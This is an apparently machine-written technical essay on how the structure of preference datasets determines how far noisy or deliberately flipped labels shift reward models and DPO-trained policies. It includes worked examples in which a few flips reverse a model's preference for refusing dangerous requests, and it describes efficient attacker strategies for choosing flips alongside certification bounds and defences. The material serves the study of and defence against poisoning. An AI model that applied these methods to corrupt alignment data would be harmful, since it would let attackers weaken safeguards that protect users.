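# How the geometry of a preference dataset determines sensitivity to noise and manipulation

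## How preference labels train a model, and what the geometry of the data means

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train a language model to give answers people prefer. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. The labels come from paid annotators, chatbot users or, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) points out, another strong language model. Some labels are wrong, and an attacker can falsify more. How far a few bad labels shift the trained model depends in part on which differences between responses the other comparisons test, how many of them test the same difference, and how large the differences are. These properties are geometric because each comparison can be described as a vector.

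### From labels to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect preference labels and train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data.

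The labels enter in the second phase, through the Bradley–Terry model, a classical formula for ranking players from wins and losses:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives an 82% chance that the label favours A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B, so a wrong label on a clear case has a strong effect on the scores.

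The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82%. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Everything a reward model learns from labels therefore comes from differences between responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best policy under the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turning this around expresses the score as β·log(π/π_ref), with π the policy's probability for the response and π_ref the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.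 That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This gap implies only a 53% chance that the chosen response would be labeled as preferred, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

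### Comparisons as vectors

A preference dataset has a geometry once each response is described by numbers, called its features. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used style features to analyze votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge the answers of two anonymous models. To estimate how much of a model's rating came from style, they computed the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists for every vote, and added these differences to a Bradley–Terry regression. They divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) differ by 0.02 in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, so the choice of scale determines which comparisons look large.

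The difference vector of a comparison is x = φ(A) − φ(B), where φ gives the features of a response. If the score is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, the score gap is θ·x and the probability that A is labelled as preferred is σ(θ·x). Training a reward model then reduces to logistic regression on difference vectors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse RLHF in this form in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. For a language model, φ is usually the network with its last layer removed, and it outputs a few thousand numbers per response.

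DPO can be simplified similarly. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The normalising terms of the two responses cancel, so each comparison again contributes only its difference vector and its label.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, collect the difference vectors of a whole dataset in one matrix, with a row for each feature and a column for each comparison. Zhu and colleagues summarise the same vectors in a covariance matrix:

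Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ) / N

For a unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the average squared component of the difference vectors along v. It is large when many comparisons differ in that direction or a few differ greatly, and zero when none do. Reversing a difference vector x does not change xxᵀ, so Σ does not depend on the labels. A developer can compute Σ before collecting any labels, and an attacker who only reverses labels cannot change it.

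Zhu and colleagues give an example in which one prompt has two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the only nonzero entry of Σ is the one for the second feature. The first feature is equal in both responses, so labels on this pair cannot show how much people value it, however many are collected.

### Coverage, redundancy, near-duplicates and close pairs

Coverage is how well a dataset's difference vectors span the directions that matter for the trained policy. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response answers yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other uses emojis and answers that it depends on one's beliefs. This pair adds some coverage of emoji use, even-handedness and concreteness, but none of refusals, because neither response refuses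 to answer.

Movva and colleagues computed the differences between the text embeddings (numerical summaries) of paired responses in seven datasets. They then decomposed these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a few readable components. They found that the kinds of differences in a dataset depend on how its responses were generated. The PRISM dataset samples responses from 21 different models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, a single model writes four candidates with deliberately diverse values, and the pairs differ in topic and outlook, although annotators in both projects received the same instruction. Some differences are also more common than others within a dataset. In the Arena data, responses differed in Markdown formatting in 45% of comparisons and in refusal in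 16%. In PRISM, they differed in giving substantive information on an abortion prompt in 4% of comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues define an exact measure of how well a dataset covers the directions that matter. They take the average features of the responses that the best policy would give, subtract a reference vector, and measure the length of the result after multiplying by (Σ + λI)^(−1/2), where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. A small value means good coverage. If the best policy lies in a direction that no comparison tests, the value can grow without limit as λ shrinks. Gaps in directions irrelevant to the best policy do not increase the value.

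Redundancy is the number of comparisons that bear on one direction beyond the minimum needed to estimate it. For example, one comparison might pair a pasta recipe that has headings and bold text with the same recipe in a plain paragraph. If the responses differ in formatting in almost half of the dataset's comparisons, losing this one hardly matters. Redundancy also arises from the way developers collect labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, annotators ranked several responses at once and the team turned each ranking into all its pairs. Four responses yield six comparisons, but the vector for A against C is the sum of those for A against B and B against C, so the six span at most three independent directions. The team found comparisons from the same ranking so correlated that the reward model overfitted after a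 single pass when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset.

The number of comparisons per feature is a crude measure of redundancy. Kusaka and colleagues worked with models that have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,800 comparisons, or 31 to 52 per feature. A smaller dataset on social reasoning has 3,820. After the researchers set aside a fifth of those for testing, they had fewer comparisons than features for every model. These averages don't show how redundancy varies within a dataset, which can have thousands more comparisons than it needs on formatting but only a handful on some rare kind of request.

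Two comparisons are near-duplicates if their difference vectors point in almost the same direction. For example, aDataset might contain both the pasta comparison and one about mending a bicycle tyre, where again one response has headings and bold text and the other gives the same steps in prose. These comparisons are near-duplicates even though they share almost no words. Ordinary deduplication compares the text instead. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, removes preference pairs with identical text and can also remove those whose character sequences largely overlap, but both tests would keep the pasta and bicycle comparisons. Conversely, comparisons with similar prompts may not be near-duplicates. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 votes from 2024, found that roughly a quarter of each day's prompts resembled earlier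 ones, and that the repeats were largely greetings. But two replies to "hello" may differ in length in one vote and in warmth in the next, and then the difference vectors have little in common.

A close pair is a comparison whose two responses are almost identical, which makes its difference vector short. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found examples in UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 chose between answers from different models. In one, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." The difference vector is zero, so the Bradley–Terry probability is one half whatever the weights, and the label carries no information. In another, both responses describe Dan taking a coke out of the cooler, but the chosen one calls him "Dan, the protagonist" and the rejected one just calls him "Dan".

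Closeness depends on the length of a single difference vector, while near-duplication depends on the angle between two of them. The formatting comparisons about pasta and bicycles are near-duplicates, but both may have long difference vectors. The pair about Dan has a short difference vector, but it may point in a direction that no other comparison in the dataset tests.

### The model's share in the geometry

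Whether a pair is close depends on the measure. *DCRM* (2025) uses two measures, the number of token edits between the responses and the difference in the log-probabilities that the starting model assigns to them. It notes that the two can give different results, because answers with very different wording may be equally probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) computes similarity from hidden embeddings, a model's internal vectors for each response, so the same pair can be close for one model and well separated for another.

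Near-duplication depends on the model as well. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a library of written skills for AI agents, compared seven text encoders on the same entries with the same cosine threshold of 0.9. The share of entries flagged as near-duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%. Those cosines compare whole texts rather than feature differences, so the percentages do not carry over to preference data, but near-duplication among difference vectors probably depends on the model too.

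A language model's features come from training, and they can keep changing while the model learns from preferences. Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis and note that InstructGPT's developers could train them further. Kusaka and colleagues treat fixed and trainable features as separate problems. When DPO updates a whole network, the difference vector is replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which changes with every step. A theorem that assumes fixed features is then an approximation, and only experiments can show how accurate it is.

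### Four ways the data can go wrong

Random noise consists of label errors that nobody chose for their effect on training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list the ordinary causes: tired annotators who contradict themselves, careless or unqualified crowdworkers, and language-model judges that hallucinate. They estimate that noise rates in public datasets range from under 2% to nearly 48%. Random errors can still follow patterns. Ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than clear ones, and a judge biased toward wordy answers will repeatedly err in the same direction.

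Chosen flips are labels that someone reverses for their effect. The obvious source is a hostile annotator, who receives a prompt and two responses and controls only the label. Kusaka and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic attack. Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker with a flip budget, the largest number of labels the attacker can reverse. Both analyses let the attacker choose from the entire dataset, whereas a real annotator controls only the comparisons in their own queue.

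Comparisons are usually dropped for innocent reasons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) removed pairs with missing content, exact duplicates, and pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from an evaluation benchmark. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) deliberately deletes a few votes to test whether a ranking of chatbots changes. Unlike flipping a label, deleting a comparison changes the geometry, because it removes a column from the matrix of difference vectors.

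An outsider who injects comparisons writes the prompt, the responses and the label, and can therefore create difference vectors in any direction the features allow. This takes more access than flipping labels, such as the ability to contribute to a public dataset that developers later download. A user who gives feedback on a chatbot has a level of control somewhere between that of a hostile annotator and an injector, because the user writes the prompt and picks the preferred response, but the system writes both responses.

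### One number of labels, two outcomes

A few labels can move the policy trained on one dataset but not the policy trained on another with the same number of labels. For example, suppose two datasets each contain 10,000 comparisons, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in either formatting or refusal of a dangerous request, but not both. The first dataset has 5,000 comparisons of each kind. The second has 9,990 on formatting and 10 on refusal. In both, 80% of the labels on refusal favour the response that refuses, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives refusing a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

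Now suppose an attacker reverses four of the labels that favour refusing, which is 0.04% of either dataset. In the first dataset, the weight falls to 1.38. In the second, only four of the ten labels still favour refusing, so the weight falls to −0.41 and the reward model scores compliance with dangerous requests above refusal. Four random errors would almost never do this, because the chance that at least one of them lands on the ten refusal comparisons is about 0.4%. Real difference vectors mix thousands of features, so the comparisons on each direction can't be counted as neatly as in this example, and the covariance matrix has to replace the count.

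## Theory: how far a few flipped labels move a linear model

For a model that is linear in its features, a short calculation gives exactly how flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss. The gradient consists of the loss's slope with respect to each parameter, and training settles where all the slopes are zero. Flipping a label makes some of them nonzero, so the parameters move until all are zero again. How far they move depends on the flipped comparison and on all the others.

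### What one flip does to the gradient

Yang and colleagues built their attack on log-linear DPO on this calculation. Let x be the difference vector of one comparison, taken as chosen response minus rejected response, and let θ_ref be the parameters of the starting model. The implied score gap is t = β x·(θ − θ_ref), and the comparison adds −log σ(t) to the loss. Its gradient is −β σ(−t) x. Reversing the label turns x into −x and t into −t, so the gradient becomes +β σ(t) x. The difference between the two is

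gradient after the flip − gradient before = β [σ(t) + σ(−t)] x = βx

because σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to one. The parameters θ have dropped out. A flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at the start of training, at the end, and anywhere in between.

Flipping a label changes the push on the score gap by a total of 1, whether the case is clear or close. At a score gap of 1.5, the model gives the correct label a probability of 82%. The correct label pushes the gap up with strength 0.18, and the wrong label pushes it down with strength 0.82. At a gap of zero, both strengths are 0.5. The wrong label pushes harder on the clear case, but the correct label it replaces was pushing less.

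At a gap of 1.5, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70, an increase equal to the gap. In general, a flip adds the gap t to the loss. Because t is a linear function of the parameters, flipping labels doesn't change the curvature of the loss at any given θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this invariance in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* to bound the effect of an attack on training.

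The identity also holds, without the factor β, for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. In both settings the length of the shift depends only on the features, so a developer can compute it for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. One defence uses these lengths to remove the comparisons with the longest shifts.

### Dividing by the curvature

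The curvature determines how far the parameters must move to cancel the tilt. For log-linear DPO it is the matrix

H = β² [ p₁(1 − p₁) x₁x₁ᵀ + … + p_N(1 − p_N) x_N x_Nᵀ ]

where p is the probability that the fitted model gives to each recorded label. Apart from the weights p(1 − p), this is the covariance matrix Σ again, multiplied by β²N. If an attacker flips a set of labels, the parameters move by approximately

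−H⁻¹ × (sum of βx over the flipped comparisons)

The shift along a direction in which H has curvature h is the gradient change in that direction divided by h. Directions with few comparisons have low curvature, so the same flip moves the parameters further along them. Yang and colleagues also prove, without approximation, that if the curvature is at least m in every direction and at every θ, the parameters move by at most the length of the summed flip vectors divided by m.

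Curvature also depends on the weights p(1 − p). A comparison has a weight of 0.25 when the model's predicted probability is 50%, 0.16 when it is 80%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. A direction can therefore have low curvature because few comparisons test it, or because the labels on it are almost unanimous.

Halving every difference vector along one direction halves how much a flip shifts the gradient but divides the curvature by four, so each flip moves the weight twice as far. The fitted weight also doubles, so reversing its sign takes the same number of flips. If all the evidence on a feature comes from pairs that differ only slightly on it, the model fits a large weight to that feature, and a few flips can turn it into a large weight of the opposite sign.

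Label flips cannot move the parameters along a direction that no comparison tests. The curvature along that direction is zero, but so is the component of every flip vector. The vulnerable directions are those that only a few comparisons test. An attacker who can add comparisons can also move the parameters along untested directions, since new difference vectors change both the gradient and the curvature. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses that attack in the same log-linear setting. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

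### Two datasets with the same preferences

Suppose responses vary in two features, A and B, and a developer has 100 comparisons. In 90 of them, the responses differ only by one unit of A. In the other ten, they differ only by one unit of B. In each group, 80% of the labels favour the response with more of the feature that differs. With β = 1 and starting parameters of zero, the fitted weight on each feature is the log-odds of its labels, which is ln(72/18) for A and ln(8/2) for B, both 1.39.

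The curvature is 90 × 0.16 = 14.4 along A and 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 along B. Dividing one flip by the curvature gives a predicted shift of 0.07 in the weight on A and 0.63 in the weight on B. The exact shifts are 0.07 and 0.54. The prediction is too high for B because the curvature rises as the labels become more evenly split, and the error grows with the number of flips. With four flips on B, the predicted shift is 2.5 and the exact shift is 1.79.

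As with the ten refusal labels in the previous section, four flips reverse the sign of B's weight, taking it to ln(4/6), or −0.41. Reversing the sign for A takes 28 flips. The first 27 produce a tie, with 45 labels on each side, and the 28th takes the log-odds to ln(44/46), or −0.04.

Now suppose the developer had collected comparisons that vary both features at once. Fifty difference vectors point along (1, 1), where one response has more of both features, and fifty along (1, −1), where one response has more of A and less of B. Dividing each vector by √2 gives it length one, as before. Of the 50 labels along (1, 1), 44 favour the response with more of both features, and of the 50 along (1, −1), 25 favour the response with more of A. The same preferences would produce roughly these counts, because equal weights of 1.39 give an 88% chance of preferring the response with more of both features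 in a (1, 1) comparison and an even chance of preferring either response in a (1, −1) comparison.

The log-odds are ln(44/6) = 1.99 along (1, 1) and ln(25/25) = 0 along (1, −1). The weight on A is their sum divided by √2, and the weight on B is their difference divided by √2, so both weights are 1.41. The weight on B turns negative when the (1, −1) group has more favourable labels than the (1, 1) group. The gap is 19 labels, and a flip in either group can narrow it by one, so the attacker needs 20 flips to reverse it. The weight on A turns negative when the two groups together have fewer than 50 favourable labels. They start with 69, so this also takes 20 flips.

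| Dataset | Flips | Favourable labels | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | none | 72 of 90 on A, 8 of 10 on B | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Separate features | 4 on B | 72 of 90 on A, 4 of 10 on B | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Separate features | 28 on A | 44 of 90 on A, 8 of 10 on B | −0.04 | 1.39 |
| Mixed features | none | 44 of 50 on (1, 1), 25 of 50 on (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Mixed features | 10 in each group, against B | 34 of 50 on (1, 1), 35 of 50 on (1, −1) | 1.13 | −0.07 |
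| Mixed features | 10 in each group, against A | 34 of 50 on (1, 1), 15 of 50 on (1, −1) | −0.07 | 1.13 |
| Mixed features | 20 on (1, 1) | 24 of 50 on (1, 1), 25 of 50 on (1, −1) | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Mixing the features raises the minimum number of flips needed to reverse a feature from 4 to 20 without adding labels. But it lowers the number needed to reverse A from 28 to 20, and to reverse both features from 32 to 20, because the same flips along (1, 1) count against both A and B. A developer who cared mostly about A would be better off with the separate features.

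Collecting more comparisons on A would not protect B in the separate dataset. With 900 more, four flips would still reverse B, although they would make up only 0.4% of the data instead of 4%.

### Unanimous labels and regularisation

An attacker can also exaggerate a preference. In the separate dataset, flipping the two unfavourable labels on B makes all ten favourable. The log-odds are then infinite, and the fitted weight grows for as long as training continues. As it grows, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero, and so does the curvature along B. No positive m then holds for every θ, so the bound with m in the denominator doesn't limit how far the weight can move.

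Their paper on defences gives two ways to restore a positive curvature. The first is to assume that training stays within some distance R of the starting parameters. No probability reaches 0 or 1 in that region, so the curvature is positive, though possibly very small, in every direction that the comparisons cover. The second is to add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters, which raises the curvature by λ in every direction. Yang and colleagues show that this penalty adds a gradient error of up to λR, because it also pulls a model trained on clean labels away from its unpenalised fit.

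With λ = 1, the clean weight on B in the separate dataset falls from 1.39 to 0.90, while the weight on A, which has nine times as many comparisons, falls only to 1.30. Making the labels on B unanimous now raises its weight to 1.63 instead of infinity, and four adverse flips take it to −0.29 instead of −0.41. This kind of regularisation limits how far an attack can move the weight, but in this example the sign still reverses at the fourth flip, because the penalty pulls the weight towards its starting value of zero and not towards the value that clean labels would give.

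Short training has a similar effect. Gradient descent needs many steps to reach the minimum along a direction of low curvature. After a few steps, the gap between the clean and the attacked model is at most the product of the number of steps, the step size and the length of the gradient change, however flat the loss is. Yang and colleagues show that with no curvature, a constant gradient error can make the gap grow in proportion to the number of steps. The full factor of one over the curvature therefore applies to a model trained to convergence, and stopping early reduces it.

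### A lower bound on the number of flips

An attacker often wants a particular policy, with parameters θ†. The gradient of the clean loss at θ†, written g†, measures how strongly the clean data push the model away from θ†. Training on the attacked data ends at θ† only if the flips cancel this gradient, so the vectors βx of the flipped comparisons must add up to −g†.

Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of flips from this condition. They assume that the features of each response have length at most one. A difference vector then has length at most 2, and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length ε at the target, it follows that

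number of flips ≥ (‖g†‖ − ε) / 2β

A smaller β weakens each flip but does not make a dataset safe, because the terms that sum to g† also contain β.

If the longest flip vector in a dataset has length L, the same argument works with L in place of 2β. In the two-feature examples, L is 1. Suppose the target in the separate dataset is to lower the weight on B to −0.41 and leave the weight on A unchanged. At that target the model predicts four favourable labels on B and the clean data contain eight, so g† has length 4 and the bound is four flips, which is the number actually needed. For A, the corresponding length is 28. When few comparisons test a direction, the curvature is low, so g† is short and a few flips can cancel it.

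The bound is less accurate when the attack needs flips in several directions. In the mixed dataset, reversing B alone takes ten flips in each group, for a total of 20. The two groups are perpendicular, so g† has length √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, and the bound is only 15 flips.

### Certificates that no attack within the budget can succeed

The lower bound assumes that all flip vectors could point the same way. Using their actual directions can give stronger guarantees. Yang and colleagues prove that either of two conditions rules out every attack that flips at most K labels.

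For the spectral-norm condition, collect the flip vectors in a matrix V with one column per comparison. The spectral norm ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch any vector. A choice of K flips corresponds to a list of zeros and K ones, which has length √K, so the flips can shift the gradient by at most √K‖V‖. No attack succeeds if

‖g†‖ − ε > √K ‖V‖

The squared spectral norm equals β²N times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This eigenvalue is the average squared component of the difference vectors along the direction in which they vary most.

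The other condition uses coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two difference vectors in the dataset, written μ. The squared length of a sum of K vectors consists of K squared lengths, each at most L², and K(K − 1) cross terms, each at most μL². No attack succeeds if

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > L² [K + μK(K − 1)]

An attacker can shift the gradient further with the same number of label flips when the flips reinforce each other. For unit flip vectors and a budget of 10 flips, the shift is at most √(10 + 0.2 × 90) = 5.3 at coherence 0.2 and √(10 + 0.9 × 90) = 9.5 at coherence 0.9. The limit would be 3.2 if all the vectors were perpendicular and 10 if they could all be parallel.

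Yang and colleagues measured coherence in samples of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a small frozen language model. A random sample had a coherence of 0.81, while a sample of the same size that they selected to avoid near-parallel vectors had a coherence of 0.26. For unit vectors and ten flips, the corresponding limits are 9.1 and 5.8.

Coherence is a crude measure because it depends only on the most similar pair in the dataset. Take 100 perpendicular unit vectors and replace one with an exact copy of another. Coherence jumps from 0 to 1, and the limit for ten flips rises from 3.2 to 10. Ten flips can achieve at most 3.5, by flipping both copies and any eight others. The spectral norm rises only from 1 to √2, which gives a limit of 4.5. Coherence also does not depend on the labels. Two copies with opposite labels still have a coherence of 1,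 yet flipping both leaves the gradient unchanged. Both two-feature datasets above contain many exact duplicates and so have a coherence of 1, although a reversal takes at least 4 flips in one and 20 in the other.

A dataset as large as HH-RLHF is likely to contain some near-duplicates, and one pair is enough to bring coherence close to 1. Large datasets could in principle have much lower coherence. The Welch bound, which *A divide-and-conquer approach for sparse recovery of high dimensional signals* (2024) uses in signal processing, gives the smallest coherence possible for a given number of vectors and dimensions. It is about 0.02 for the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF and the 3,072 features of the smallest model that Kusaka and colleagues used.

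For unit vectors, the spectral norm gives a tighter bound than counting flips only if the attacker flips a larger fraction of the dataset than the share of total variation along its most common direction. If the 160,800 vectors were spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, the spectral bound on the gradient shift from 1,000 flips would be 229, compared with 1,000 from counting. If formatting alone accounted for a tenth of the variation, the spectral bound would be about 4,000, which is useless because counting already gives 1,000. The dominant direction loosens the spectral bound even for targets unrelated to formatting.

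The same reasoning gives a sharper test. To cancel g†, the flips must contribute a total of at least ‖g†‖ − ε in the direction of −g†. A developer can compute each comparison's contribution in that direction and add up the K largest. If the total is below ‖g†‖ − ε, no attack with K or fewer flips can reach the target. For the reversal of B in the mixed dataset, each useful flip contributes 0.71 towards the required 14.1, so the test gives a minimum of 20 flips, which is the number actually needed.

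Each of these tests covers only one target, so a developer who wants to exclude every policy with a negative weight on refusal has to check the whole set of such policies. The tolerance ε applies to the gradient rather than the policy, so where curvature is low, a model can end up near the target even if the gradient at the target is noticeable. To exclude every policy within a distance d of the target, ε has to be at least d times the largest curvature in that region. Failing a test does not show that an attack exists, since the limits may be loose.

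### Finding the best flips

An attacker who wants to reach θ† with as few flips as possible must find the smallest set of flip vectors that adds up to −g†. This is a version of sparse approximation, a standard signal processing problem of building a given vector from a few members of a fixed collection. Sparse approximation usually allows any coefficients, but here each must be 0 or 1 because the attacker either flips a label or leaves it.

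The problem is NP-hard even with a single feature, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the responses differ in that feature by whole numbers, hitting a target exactly means finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which is the subset-sum problem. Checking every option quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten labels out of 100.

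This hardness offers little protection. A greedy attacker can pick the flip vector that best matches the remaining gap, subtract it and repeat. Yang and colleagues prove that a greedy method of this kind finds the right set if all flip vectors are equally long, the target is exactly reachable with K flips, and coherence is below 1/(2K − 1). For ten flips, the limit is about 0.053. Coherence in their real data was far higher, but in their experiments the method often worked even when the conditions for the guarantee were far from met. Low coherence limits what a given number of flips can achieve, but it also makes the best flips easier to identify. In highly redundant data the attacker hardly needs to search, because many flips are interchangeable, as with B, where any four of the eight favourable labels will do.

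The difficulty also depends on the attacker wanting an exact policy. Someone who only wants to lower the weight on refusal can estimate each flip's effect on that weight by multiplying the flip vector by H⁻¹, then choose the K comparisons that lower it most. The effects approximately add up, so this attack requires sorting rather than a combinatorial search.

### What survives for nonlinear policies

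If developers freeze a network and train only its last layer as a reward model, the score is linear in the features and the identity holds exactly. The effect on the policy is harder to predict, because it also depends on the optimiser and the penalty in the reinforcement learning stage.

When DPO trains a whole network, a flip still adds the score gap to the loss, but the gap is no longer a linear function of the parameters. The gradient shift becomes

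β [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Yang and colleagues prove this formula for any differentiable policy. It is exact at each θ but changes as θ changes, and flips now bend the loss surface as well as tilting it. An attacker can still compute the vectors at a target θ† and look for flips that cancel the gradient there. That makes the target a stationary point, where the slopes are zero. The loss of a neural network can have many such points, and training may end at a different one. The bound with m in the denominator also fails, since the loss does not curve upwards everywhere.

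A small test by Yang and colleagues in the defence paper gives a first indication of how much the vectors change. They attacked a network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features by flipping 30% of 6,000 labels. The 30% of comparisons with the longest flip vectors included 41% of the flipped comparisons at the start of training and between 41% and 46% near the end, depending on the training method. This overlap is fairly stable, but it does not measure how far individual vectors turned, and a language model that updates all its layers has much more freedom to change its features.

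Influence functions use the same rule, dividing the gradient change by the curvature, as a local approximation of how a fitted model responds to a small change in its data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) derives an influence function for DPO with flipped labels, assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction at the fitted parameters. Large networks usually have flat directions, so satisfying this assumption requires a regulariser or a restriction to fewer parameters. The curvature is also hard to compute, so *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) replaces the inverse of H with an approximation based on dot products between gradients. It compresses the gradient of each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes so that a whole preference dataset fits in storage. Its estimates of a label's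 influence therefore contain errors from the local approximation, the approximate curvature and the compression.

Exact guarantees against label flips exist for very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training a classifier with a suitable loss is equivalent to fitting a linear model with fixed features determined by the network's architecture. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this equivalence to turn the search for the worst label flips into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle at moderate size. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives an exact certificate that can be computed in polynomial time. Both papers certify whether label flips can change a classifier's prediction for one test example. They don't cover preference data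 or networks that learn new features during training.

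## Theory: how many wrong labels any method can survive

The flip counts so far are for one method, logistic regression on difference vectors. A more robust method might withstand flips that reverse a logistic fit. Statisticians have proved limits for whole classes of methods, and one of these limits depends only on how the data vectors are arranged.

### The hyperplane bound

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted outcomes that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models* (Mizera and Müller, 1999) studies fixed designs, where an adversary can replace outcomes but not the design vectors, which describe the conditions of each measurement. The motivating case is a planned experiment, where the experimenter sets the conditions and knows them exactly. Label flipping has the same structure,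 with difference vectors as the design and labels as the outcomes. The main difference is that the outcomes in the paper are real numbers, each equal to x·θ plus an error.

The limit, which Müller published in 1995, covers every regression-equivariant estimator. For such an estimator, adding x·b to every outcome moves the estimate by exactly b. Least squares has this property, and so do all the robust estimators that Mizera and Müller consider. Let N be the number of outcomes and M the largest number of design vectors that lie in one hyperplane through the origin. Then

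breakdown point ≤ ⌊(N − M + 1)/2⌋ / N

where the brackets mean rounding down.

This is because only N − M outcomes carry information about the direction b perpendicular to that hyperplane, since x·b is zero for the other M. Suppose an adversary adds t·x·b to half of the informative outcomes. The resulting data have two equally good explanations. Either the true parameters are θ and someone shifted this half, or the true parameters are θ + tb and someone shifted the other half back. Any single estimate is at least half the distance between θ and θ + tb from one of them, so the adversary can make the error in one of the two cases as large as they like by increasing t. Equivariance makes the two cases mirror images, so an estimator that fails in either one also fails on the original data under a corruption of the same size.

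Designs with the same 1,000 outcomes in 10 dimensions can have very different ceilings. If the design consists of ten independent directions with 100 repeats each, a hyperplane can contain nine of the directions, so M is 900. The ceiling is then 50 outcomes, or 5%, and an adversary who corrupts half of the repeats on one direction defeats every equivariant estimator. If the repeats are uneven, with 955 outcomes on one direction and five on each of the other nine, corrupting three outcomes is enough. If the vectors are instead in general position, meaning that no hyperplane through the origin contains more than nine of them, M is 9 and the ceiling is 496 outcomes, or 49.6%.

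The two small datasets from the previous section follow the same pattern. If the outcomes were real numbers, the ceiling would be 5 for the dataset with 90 comparisons on A and 10 on B, and 25 for the dataset with 50 comparisons along each mixed direction. Logistic regression reversed its first sign after 4 flips in the first dataset and 20 in the second.

*Calculating the Breakdown Point of Sparse Linear Models* (Cho, Chen and Ding, 2009) interprets N − M as the degree of redundancy, which is the smallest number of measurements whose loss would leave some direction untested. In its example, 26 sensors on an assembly line monitor 12 possible positioning errors. If the measurements were in general position, the redundancy would be 15 and the ceiling would be 8 sensors. But many of the sensors measure overlapping combinations of errors, so the redundancy is only 5 and the ceiling is 3.

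Finding M exactly is NP-hard, so a developer with thousands of features could not expect to compute it in general. But an upper limit on the ceiling is easy to find. If the two options differ on some feature in only ten of a dataset's comparisons, all the other comparisons lie in one hyperplane, so the ceiling is at most 5 however large the dataset is.

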